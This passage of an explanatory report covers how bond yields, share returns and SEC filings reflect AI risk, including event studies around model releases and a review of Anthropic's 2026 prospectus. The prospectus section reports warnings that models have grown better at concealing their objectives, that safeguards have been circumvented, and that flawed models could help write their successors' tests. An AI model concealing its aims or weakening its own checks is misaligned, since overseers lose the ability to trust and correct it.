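|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with faster progress | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with faster progress | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower progress | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with slower progress | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong that yields fell within three weeks of releases that suggested faster progress. The evidence that the fall lasted six weeks is weaker, because more unrelated news enters the longer window. The same pattern appears when the releases are ranked by how far they moved the forecast. Larger shifts towards an earlier date went with larger falls in yields over three weeks, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, but the relationship was not significant over six weeks.

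A few coincidences could drive the results in a sample of 30. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when yields could have fallen for other reasons. Dropping any single date changes the results little, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes them statistically insignificant. The falls in yields around the 17 releases remain after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, at least for longer maturities.

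Disappointing releases did not raise yields, although a simple story about AI progress would predict a rise. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose around them, by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17 releases.

The choice of models matters at least as much as the choice of test. All 30 dates come from companies that keep their flagship models closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download, modify and run. Over the 15 trading days on each side of a release, the median change in long-term Treasury yields was about −10 basis points for closed models and about +10 for open ones. With the two groups combined, the change was roughly zero.

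Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved by model performance, or between Chinese and other open models. Whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later also made little difference, which fits poorly with the distinction Andrews and Farboodi emphasise. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that suggested faster progress, though with less statistical significance. The difference between open and closed models is more certain than the rise in yields around open ones, which some of Björkegren's tests could not distinguish from the general trend.

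The total size of the effect is also in doubt. Thirty falls of 10 basis points would add up to three percentage points if nothing reversed them. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) adds up the changes in four estimates of the neutral rate during three-day windows around AI news, and finds a total fall of only 23 to 35 basis points. These windows are much shorter, so they would miss news that leaked a week or two early. The estimates also exclude the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long-term bonds. According to the bond manager PIMCO, a falling term premium explains about half of the decline in long-term yields around model releases.

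Many estimates of the neutral rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch attribute about a fifth of the rise in their own estimate to news about government deficits and none of it to news from Federal Reserve meetings. They call the rest a puzzle. AI could have contributed through information that reached investors gradually, on days that nobody would list as AI events, but news tied to specific dates provides no evidence of this.

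### What could make yields fall

To turn the fall in yields into a change in beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used forward yields, which are the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. They looked at loans that start ten years from now and end 11 to 20 years from now, by which time AI should have affected growth. In their model, news about expected growth or extinction moves all these forward yields by the same amount. News that makes long-run growth more uncertain moves the distant ones more, because the uncertainty compounds. The actual falls were about equal at every horizon, which suggests that uncertainty about growth played little part. That leaves

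γ × (change in μ) + (change in δ) = −0.098 percentage points

for the average release. Here δ covers any event after which investments no longer matter, including a post-scarcity economy as well as extinction. If the whole change came from expected growth and γ is 2, investors lowered their forecast by 0.049 percentage points a year. If it all came from δ, they lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

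The data don't determine which of these is correct, because there is one equation and two unknowns. Investors could even have raised their growth forecasts by 0.05 points if they also cut the probability they assigned to an extreme outcome by about 0.2 points. The growth figure also depends on γ. With the slope of 0.53 from the cross-country evidence, it would be about 0.18 points instead of 0.049.

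Over 30 releases, the changes add up to 1.47 percentage points of yearly growth or 2.93 percentage points of yearly probability. For the probability to fall that far, investors in 2022 must have put it at 2.93% a year or more, which is about a 25% chance per decade. Few people would say that bond investors believed this in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

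Comparing assets that pay on the same date can test whether beliefs about extreme outcomes explain all the price changes around the model releases. As the previous section showed, a change in the chance of extinction leaves the relative prices of such assets unchanged. Around the releases, however, ordinary Treasury bonds of about nine years and longer became more expensive relative to TIPS due on the same date. Something other than beliefs about extinction must therefore have changed, and expected long-run inflation probably fell. But the test can't show that beliefs about extinction stayed the same.

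Fear of a disaster that people survive could also explain the falls, since it lowers safe yields. With the disaster from the previous section, which makes a dollar 7.7 times as valuable, each additional 0.1 percentage points of yearly probability lowers the safe yield by about 0.67 points. Investors would need to raise their estimate of the probability by only about 0.015 points per release to produce the whole fall of 0.098 points. Since this risk would be the same each year, it would lower all the forward yields equally, so the evidence against growing uncertainty doesn't rule it out. The falls could therefore mean that investors became more afraid of AI, less afraid of it, or less optimistic about growth.

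Several economists have proposed explanations in which investors simply expect AI to succeed:

- **Unequal gains.** The people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who profit from AI. In Maresca's model, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, and households that expect to lose out want more safe savings. The result depends on the set-up, since an earlier model in Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, predicts significant upward pressure on interest rates.
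- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy households save a larger share of what they gain. If AI makes them richer, their savings push down interest rates. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, optimism first raises the real rate, because companies need money to build, and the rate is lower only once the new capital is in place. This can explain a fall in long-term yields only if investors look past the building phase.
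- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth brings in more tax, so good news about AI may make the US government a safer borrower, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened around good news, but it did not.

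Björkegren's contrast between closed and open models allows a rough comparison of these explanations. Closed models plausibly concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones spread them, so unequal gains could explain why yields fell for closed models and rose for open ones. The public-debt explanation fits less well, because an open model that speeds up growth should also improve the government's finances. But the contrast also fits a belief that open models make an extreme outcome more likely and closed ones less likely. And companies may need to borrow more to run open models on their own computers, which would raise yields without any change in beliefs about the distant future.

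### Using a yield in an assessment

An assessor can use yields to reject extreme claims about what bond buyers believe. If the marginal buyer saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, ten-year real yields would be almost 7 percentage points higher, unless something else lowered them by as much. Chow and colleagues similarly concluded in their original 2023 post that low long-term yields mean either that transformative AI is decades away or that the market is badly wrong. That choice is too narrow for risks of the size most assessments consider, because investors can hold several beliefs whose effects on yields cancel out.

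Suppose investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which adds 1.05 points to the ten-year yield, and a 0.16% yearly chance of the survivable disaster, which subtracts about 1.05 points. The yield doesn't move, although investors now fear both. An assessor who cites a normal yield as evidence that investors see no catastrophic risk is therefore assuming that they have ruled out one of the two dangers.

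A fall in yields after a model release gives bond investors a reason to treat AI news as a source of interest-rate risk, because a 30-year zero-coupon bond gains or loses about 3% of its value when its yield moves by 10 basis points. The fall is poor evidence that the model is safe.

An assessor who wants to include extinction risk in a valuation should take the probability from an explicit forecast, with a date, and convert it into a hazard rate. The assessor must then decide how much of that rate to add to the market yield. All of it should be added if bond buyers ignore the risk, but if they already share the forecast, adding it would count the same risk twice. The assessor cannot tell which is true from the yield alone, and so should state the assumption and give the value both ways.

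## Testing whether shares exposed to AI risk earn a premium

Bond yields combine everything investors expect from AI. Shares allow a finer comparison because an AI shock would hurt some companies more than others. If investors fear that such a shock would come in bad times, the shares it would hurt most should earn a risk premium.

Researchers measure how shares behave when newspapers report on AI risk, because they can't observe how shares would behave in an AI disaster that hasn't happened. They treat that news as a pricing factor, meaning a common influence that affects companies' returns to different degrees.

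### How the test works

The researcher first builds a daily index of news about AI risk, with higher values on days when more articles discuss it. Share prices should already reflect the news that investors expected, so the test uses only the surprise in the index. A simple way to measure the surprise is to forecast each day's index from the previous day's and subtract the forecast from the actual value. Suppose the forecast is 1 plus half of yesterday's index. If yesterday's index was 4, the forecast is 3, and an actual value of 5 is a surprise of +2.

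The next step is to estimate each share's sensitivity to these surprises, called its beta. Here are four days of returns for three imaginary shares, after subtracting the market's movement:

| Day | Surprise | Share A | Share B | Share C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1.1% | +0.2% | −0.9% |
| 2 | −1 | −0.3% | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| 3 | 0 | +0.2% | −0.4% | −0.1% |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5% | +0.1% | +0.7% |

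Because the surprises average zero, beta is the sum of surprise × return divided by the sum of the squared surprises. A's beta is (2.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.5, so A tends to gain 0.5% for each unit of surprise. B's beta is 0 and C's is −0.5.

At the end of the month, the researcher sorts the shares by beta, buys the top group (here A), shorts the bottom group (C) and holds both positions for a month. If A returns 1.4% and C returns 0.8%, the spread is 0.6 percentage points. Some of that may be an ordinary reward for market risk. If A normally moves 1.2% and C moves 1% for every 1% move in the market, and the market beats cash by 1% that month, market risk explains 0.2 points of the spread. The remaining 0.4 points are the alpha, the return that known influences don't explain. Real studies use hundreds of shares in each group, average the results over many months, and also allow for influences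 such as company size and recent price trends.

A Fama–MacBeth regression uses every share instead of only the extremes. Each month, the researcher fits a line relating shares' returns to their previously estimated betas. In the example, the slope is 0.6, meaning that shares with one extra unit of beta earned 0.6% more. The average slope over many months is the estimated price of risk. If four months gave slopes of 0.6, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average would be 0.4 and its standard error about 0.22. Dividing the average by its standard error gives a t-statistic of about 1.9. In a long sample, a value above about 2 is significant at the 5% level.

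The expected sign of the premium depends on whether investors see a rise in the index as bad news. If the index rises when AI becomes more dangerous, share A gains on bad news and so acts as insurance. Investors should then accept a lower return on it, as they do on AI shares in Chen's model. A higher return on A suggests either that investors took a rise in the index as good news or that something else produced the return.

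### Four factors from ten years of news

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) applied this procedure to *The Wall Street Journal*. Of 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025, 7,787 contained both a term for AI and a word for risk or uncertainty. A statistical model identified 18 topics in these articles by grouping words that tend to appear together. Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each topic and dropped four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 described a harm from AI.

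Software then compared each remaining topic's leading words with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven domains. It excluded weak matches, and only four domains received any topics. The alphas below come from Shen's main specification and are monthly differences between the fifth of shares with the highest betas and the fifth with the lowest.

| Domain | Topics used | Monthly alpha | t-statistic | Significant Fama–MacBeth estimates |
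|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 0 | no factor | | |
| Privacy and security | 4 | −0.37% to −0.33% | −1.0 to −0.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0.49% to 0.57% | 1.8 to 2.2 | 30 of 30 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 5 | 0.42% to 0.47% | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0 of 30 |
| Human–computer interaction | 0 | no factor | | |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | −0.25% to −0.10% | −0.7 to −0.3 | 0 of 30 |
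| System safety, failures and limitations | 0 | no factor | | |

Misinformation is the only factor with a reliable premium, worth roughly 6% to 7% a year. The 30 regressions combine three periods for estimating beta with five sets of controls, each with and without an adjustment for industry. They all use the same news and largely the same returns, so their results are not independent. The premium also appears in data that end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the later boom in AI news can't fully explain it.

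The sorted portfolios give weaker support. Before adjustment for other influences, the misinformation spread was 0.43% a month, with a t-statistic of only 1.5. Across all of Shen's methods for estimating betas and alphas, 24 of 75 alphas were significant at the 10% level and 10 at the 5% level. The misuse factor's alphas were nearly as large as misinformation's but less precise, which is poor evidence that investors care about misinformation but not misuse.

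A more serious problem is that the difference in betas hardly lasted. When Shen formed the groups, the average beta of the top fifth exceeded that of the bottom fifth by 0.0916. In the following month, when the groups earned their returns, the gap was 0.0044, about a twentieth as large. Most of the first gap was therefore estimation error or an exposure that quickly disappeared. The estimated price of risk in the regressions was about 0.04 per unit of beta, so a gap of 0.0044 would add less than 0.02% a month to returns. Errors in the betas push this estimate towards zero, so the true price could be much higher. But investors would then have to demand a very large reward for an exposure that barely showed in their returns.

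The timing may contribute to the problem. Shen matches each day's news with the next trading day's return to avoid using articles that investors had not yet seen. If prices react within hours, the betas miss most of the reaction.

### A misinformation factor built from policy news

The misinformation factor comes from a single topic, whose ten leading words include "trump", "election", "policy" and "government" but no word for AI or false information. The software assigned 36% of this topic to misinformation, 30% to misuse and 34% to socioeconomic harm. The factor is therefore coverage of the topic multiplied by 0.36. Multiplying a series by a constant doesn't change its t-statistics, so the same series would have passed the same tests if it had been labelled misuse or socioeconomic harm.

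Its peaks mostly coincide with news about AI rules, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, the US executive order of October 2023 and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets a rise in the factor as greater regulatory clarity. On that view, high-beta shares do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they are uncertain, so investors want extra return for holding them. The finding that high-beta companies expand their assets faster supports this interpretation, because companies that are investing heavily have more to gain from settled rules.

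Other studies make it doubtful that policy news usually reassures investors. In *Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) built a newspaper index of uncertainty about AI's economic effects that rose around the same US executive order. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025; not the Shen cited above) found that companies that discussed AI most in their earnings calls lagged those that discussed it least by 1.84% after the order. The companies that discussed AI most don't necessarily have high misinformation betas, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, the clarity interpretation is based on articles from the factor's peaks, and nobody has shown whether the news on ordinary days was reassuring or worrying.

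Kris Shen also found a premium that depended on how much weight large companies received. With companies weighted by size, the tenth that discussed AI most outperformed the tenth that discussed it least by a monthly alpha of 0.67% to 0.99%. The spread was negative when every company counted equally. Shen attributes this to established AI companies bearing most of the regulatory risk, while investors value smaller newcomers for their opportunities and accept lower returns on them. If this is right, investors want compensation for the risk of regulation, and harm from AI affects the premium only to the extent that it leads to regulation.

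### Why there is no factor for system safety

System safety is the domain closest to catastrophic risk. It covers AI that pursues its own goals or has dangerous capabilities, as well as ordinary unreliability. None of the 14 topics had any weight on it, so Shen could not test it. The study does not show whether investors price catastrophic risk.

The newspaper did cover the subject, even though the factor is missing. Shen gives "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction" as an example of a headline that clearly identifies an AI risk, but such articles did not form a topic of their own. The closest match may be the topic led by the words "google", "human", "model" and "system", and the software assigned 71% of that topic to misuse and the rest to privacy and security.

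The lack of a significant premium for the misuse factor is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The misuse domain includes weapons and mass harm, but the factor also contains the whole of a topic whose top words are "student", "school", "fund" and "university", so any reaction to news about AI-designed weapons would be hard to detect. A better test would classify articles one by one and build an index only from those about loss of control or mass harm. Even that index would mainly measure fear of disasters that markets survive, rather than fear of extinction.

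### Climate and cyber risk

Research on climate change produced a similar result with the same kind of topic model. In *Dissecting Climate Risks*, Faccini, Matin and Skiadopoulos (2022) used Reuters articles published between 2000 and 2018 to build factors for natural disasters, global warming, international summits and US climate policy. Only the US climate policy factor earned a premium, and only after November 2012. The premium was 0.30% to 0.59% a month between the top and bottom fifths of shares.

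They also suspected that rising coverage had reassured investors, in their case that strict rules were not coming. To check, they read 3,500 articles and marked whether each pointed to more or less risk of government action. They then built a new factor that rose with this risk. After 2012 it earned a negative premium, as it should if shares that gain on bad news act as insurance. Classifying AI policy articles in a similar way would be a good test of Shen's explanation.

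Even a careful climate study may not settle whether a risk earns a premium. Dangl, Halling and Salbrechter (2023) used a different measure of exposure to climate news and found a positive premium for physical climate risk, which Faccini and colleagues did not. Dangl and colleagues also found that the premium for regulatory risk turned negative after about 2012. In *Are Climate-Change Risks Reflected in Stock Prices?*, a summary of their work, Faccini, Matin and Skiadopoulos say that the market may be mispricing physical climate risk, or that the risk may not matter much financially, and that their study can't tell which. The same two explanations would be possible if a proper AI safety factor earned no premium.

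Cybersecurity has an advantage over both because attacks on companies are common enough to test whether a measure of exposure predicts them. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020) scored companies by how closely their risk disclosures resembled those of companies that hackers later attacked. Companies scoring one standard deviation higher were about 93% more likely to be attacked later. As expected with a risk premium, shares in high-scoring companies returned up to 8.3% a year more than shares in low-scoring ones, but did worse on days when public concern about hacking rose.

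*Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (Celeny and Maréchal, 2024) used a different method of comparing texts and estimated a premium of 6.93% a year for shares more exposed to cyber risk. However, *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia* (2024) describes a study in which shares more exposed to cybercrime later earned less.

### Returns from exposure to AI use

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found much larger returns when they studied AI use. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, and measured how strongly each share moved with weekly growth in the use of these models from January 2024 to April 2026. The 20% of shares with the highest sensitivity beat the 20% with the lowest by 60.4 basis points a week.

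Compounded over a year, that is about 37%, which seems too high to be a normal reward for bearing risk. More likely, investors kept learning during those two years that AI would help some companies more than they had expected. Borri and colleagues accept that this is possible. Leaving out the weeks when leading laboratories released new models reduces the spread to 34.3 basis points, but investors can also revise their expectations gradually. An assessor shouldn't add either figure to a discount rate as a premium for AI risk.

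### Warning signs

Three features of these studies should make a reader cautious:

- The explanation came after the result. Shen took the domain labels from an outside catalogue and predicted that misinformation was the likeliest to matter, but did not predict whether its premium would be positive or negative. A negative premium would have had an equally plausible explanation, that investors value shares which gain when misinformation spreads.
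- The researcher tested several factors at once. With four independent factors that have no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 19%. A simple correction divides the 5% by four, which raises the required t-statistic to about 2.5. For misinformation, all 20 regressions with betas estimated over three or six months pass, but the ten using twelve months fail, as do all the alphas in the table above.
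- The sample contains no catastrophe. A share's reaction to newspaper articles may then say little about how it would behave in a disaster, and the returns omit the losses for which a premium is supposed to compensate.

The earlier example of a survivable disaster shows how a sample with no disasters overstates the average premium. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the share that would pay only 20 if it happened cost 100.5, and the one that would pay 80 cost 105.2. In a year without a disaster both pay 100, so the riskier share returns about 4.4 percentage points more. When the chance of disaster is included, its average advantage is about 3.8 points. The returns in Shen's study cover 105 months, and a period that long would have a 92% chance of containing no such disaster.

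A premium of 4.4 points a year would also be easy to miss. It equals about 0.37% a month, and the standard error of Shen's misinformation alpha is about 0.25% a month, so the expected t-statistic is only about 1.5. A test this noisy would usually find no significant premium, even if investors fully priced in the disaster and the researcher sorted the shares perfectly.

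## Reading a company's AI risk disclosures

Market prices contain little information about AI catastrophes. Companies describe AI dangers more directly in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue if those descriptions mislead them. But lawyers write the filings partly to win such lawsuits. A reader therefore has to work out which warnings reflect something the company knows and which it would have included anyway.

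### What the law requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, calls for "a discussion of the material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the SEC first asked for such warnings in 1964, in "short, concise paragraphs", and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Companies must now put generic risks last, under their own heading, and add a summary if the warnings exceed 15 pages.

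A risk is material if a reasonable investor would want to know about it before deciding. The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and size, so even an unlikely catastrophe can belong in a prospectus. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, a 0.1% chance of losing the whole company is an expected loss of $1.5 billion.

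The law is strictest about share offerings. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't use that defense.

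Section 11 caps the purchase price used to calculate damages at the offer price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A buyer who paid $111.50 and sued after the shares fell to $70 could claim at most $13 a share, despite having lost $41.50.

Investors who sue over an annual report usually have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. Since 1995, a federal safe harbour has also protected listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Courts may still excuse a failed forecast in a prospectus if it came with specific warnings, so a company selling shares for the first time has good reason to warn about every risk it can think of.

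Warning investors that an event might happen may not protect a company if the event has already happened. Shareholders sued Facebook, alleging that it told investors outsiders might misuse its users' data when it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A federal appeals court let that part of the case proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question.

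The SEC also pursues companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In January 2025 it charged Presto Automation, which had promoted an AI system for taking drive-through orders although most orders still needed human help. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counts 23 AI-related SEC cases in federal court since 2000. Most involved promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place. Only three involved public companies, all small. Almost none of these cases concerned companies that understated AI's dangers, so they provide little guidance on how much a developer must disclose about safety.

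### Why companies list so many risks

Leaving out a warning can cost a company far more than adding one, and the company pays no penalty for warnings that never come true. Suppose a paragraph costs $5,000 in lawyers' time, and omitting it would expose the company to a $100 million settlement if the event it warns about happened. Including the paragraph saves money on average whenever the chance of that settlement is above 1 in 20,000.

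Speaking candidly about AI risks is legally risky for a company. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Accident victims, for example, could cite them as proof that the company knew of the danger. The safest wording for a company is therefore broad enough to cover almost any event without admitting knowledge of a particular one.

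A general warning about AI risk is weak evidence that a company has a serious AI problem. Suppose 95% of companies with such a problem would include a warning, but so would 80% of companies without one. A reader who initially put the chance of a serious problem at 10% should raise it to only about 12% after finding the warning. If 40% of companies with a problem would describe a specific incident, compared with 2% of the others, finding such a description should raise the estimate from 10% to about 69%.

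The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants shorter filings. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complains that the current rules bury shareholders in immaterial information, and announces a full review. In February 2026 he floated two changes to the risk disclosure rules, described in Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). The SEC could publish a list of common hazards, such as natural disasters, for companies to refer to instead of repeating them. It could also create a safe harbour for companies that fail to disclose the effects of widely publicised events.

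A shared list would help readers if it held the standard sentences about AI and each company's own disclosures covered only what was particular to that company. The safe harbour is riskier for readers because a well-known cyberattack using AI might hurt one bank far more than others, and that bank's investors need to know about it. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that companies and industry groups have asked the SEC for new safe harbours and investors have objected. New York City's comptroller, whose office oversees the city's pension investments, told the SEC that liability makes disclosures more reliable.

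The SEC has also made formal proposals that would affect where and when investors find these warnings. Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues explain in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (2026) that a proposal of 19 May would let many more listed companies sell new shares using the short Form S-3. That form relies on the company's existing reports, so the risk section of its annual report would more often become part of an offering and be subject to stricter liability. Davis Polk, in *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework* (2026), expected that final rules could arrive by the end of the year and affect offerings in 2027.

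Another proposal would introduce half-yearly reports that include material changes to earlier risk disclosures, according to the law firm Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. Large companies would have 40 days to file them. If a large company switched to half-yearly reporting, a new AI risk that arose in January might not appear in its regular reports until about 9 August, compared with a deadline of about 10 May under quarterly reporting.

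### What annual reports tell investors about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies for AI-related terms. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk sections rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to over 43% in reports for 2024, and most of the increase came after 2022.

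In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some of them may face real danger from other people's AI, such as more convincing fraud. Others probably mentioned AI because their competitors did. The average company wrote only 2.7 sentences about AI risks.

Two of the researchers labelled 444 sentences from 50 companies by the kinds of risk they described. The sample included the ten largest listed US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on harms such as cyberattacks, privacy breaches and unreliable systems, and 2 on reputation. A sentence could count towards more than one category.

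None of the sentences mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, job losses caused by AI or risks from many AI agents interacting, although the sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop advanced models. An investor would have found almost nothing in them about catastrophic risk. The researchers collected only sentences that contained an AI term, so they may have missed a few relevant ones.

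They also judged many of the disclosures to be vague or standard wording, but did not count them. One exception was the IT services company Cognizant, which explained that testing new AI systems for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. An analyst can at least ask how much that testing costs.

Companies now use AI to write some of this text. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study its author co-wrote, which analyzed more than 5 million sentences from US risk disclosures between 2019 and 2024. The number of sentences that appeared to be AI-generated rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Disclosures with more such sentences were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company. In the minutes after their release, trading volumes were lower, prices reacted less, and new information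 took longer to affect prices, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

This does not prove that AI made the disclosures less informative, because companies with nothing new to report may be more willing to let AI draft them. The 38% rise also implies that the researchers' method labeled many sentences "AI-generated" before ChatGPT existed. It was probably flagging formulaic human writing too, so it may partly measure how formulaic a text is. Either way, an assessor can't assume that a clear, concise risk section is informative.

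### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 contains far more about AI risk than any of these annual reports. Its risk section runs to over 90 pages and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's when it went public, according to Mills. Nearly all of Anthropic's business depends on AI, so some of the difference would exist even if both companies were equally frank.

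ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the most famous warning in full. Anthropic says people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't apply appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. They consider the danger greatest if someone misuses, copies or weaponises the systems, or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy. In this warning, Anthropic gives no probability or date and doesn't say whether its own safeguards are good enough.

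Elsewhere, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards against misuse are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also says that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. These statements are more useful to an investor than the warning about existential risk, because they describe the present and concern disasters that shareholders might survive.

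The most distinctive risks come from Anthropic's use of its own AI. In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic says Claude models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out research, including safety research. If a model behaved badly in this work, it could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models. *Anthropic's IPO statement*, by the blogger Carpenter (2026), quotes a related warning that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next, "compounding across successive versions". Anthropic adds that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

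Software companies normally test a product with tools and people independent of it. At Anthropic, however, a flawed Claude model might help write the tests that its successor has to pass. An assessor should ask which of Anthropic's safety checks don't rely on Claude, because those that do could look like several layers of protection but all fail together.

Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, which could make its safety measurements less reliable. Safety can also create political risk. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it sets on military use could lead customers to delay purchases.

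Some of the relevant material comes after the risk section. More than 60 pages later, on page 186, Carpenter found warnings that AI could concentrate wealth and power and that misaligned systems could cause large-scale harm in ways their operators can't see. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's business therefore depends on a process that the company says could compound hidden flaws, and it can't greatly reduce that risk without giving up part of its plan.

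### Two criticisms of the prospectus

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its dangers, argues that Anthropic plays down both those dangers and its willingness to pay for safety. He says that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary business matters.

The criticism is fair for extinction, because Dario Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25% is much stronger than a statement that people have concerns. It is less convincing for other catastrophes, since Anthropic warns directly that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Some of the flat tone also comes from the law, because Item 105 requires companies to explain what makes their shares risky. Anthropic therefore follows its warning about compounding flaws by explaining that they could limit its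 ability to release useful models. Readers who want to estimate the harm itself have to look beyond this effect on the business.

Other readers thought the warning was overblown. The blogger Reece (2026) responded to a Reuters report about it in September with "Yawn", and put the risk to humanity at 0%. A company can't satisfy both kinds of reader with general statements. More detail about what its models have done in tests would make their disagreement more productive.

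Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's risk disclosures left out harm to the public, and found in them one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. Yet a study in Poland found that doctors' skills declined after they had worked with AI. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

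Anthropic's reports as a public benefit corporation are a place to start, because Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results. A Public Risk Statement would be especially useful to diversified owners, who bear some of the costs of these risks through the other companies they own. But unless someone could sue over false or missing information, companies might fill it with the same general language they use now.

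### Comparing other developers

Meta, which also develops large AI models, offers a useful contrast to Anthropic. In its annual report for 2024, Meta warned that it may be unable to see or control how outsiders use the technology. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who quote this warning, found that the largest technology companies often presented harm as something other people might cause with AI and rarely acknowledged their own role in building it.

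Meta's shorter warnings don't show that its models are safer. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so an AI accident of a given size is less likely to be material to its shareholders than to Anthropic's. Meta's report is also almost two years older than Anthropic's prospectus, and AI has advanced greatly since then. Comparing the two companies' current safety would require filings from the same period and outside evidence.

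SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its own offering in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus is harder to compare with Anthropic's by length because it also covers rockets and satellites. A better comparison would check only the passages on AI, to see whether each developer describes failures of its own models or only dangers common to the industry.

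OpenAI has filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that the offering was likely to come next year. Companies must publish a confidential filing at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares to investors. Until then, OpenAI's private shareholders can't use the filing to check what the company says about safety.

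### A procedure for reading a disclosure

Five questions help to separate information from standard warnings:

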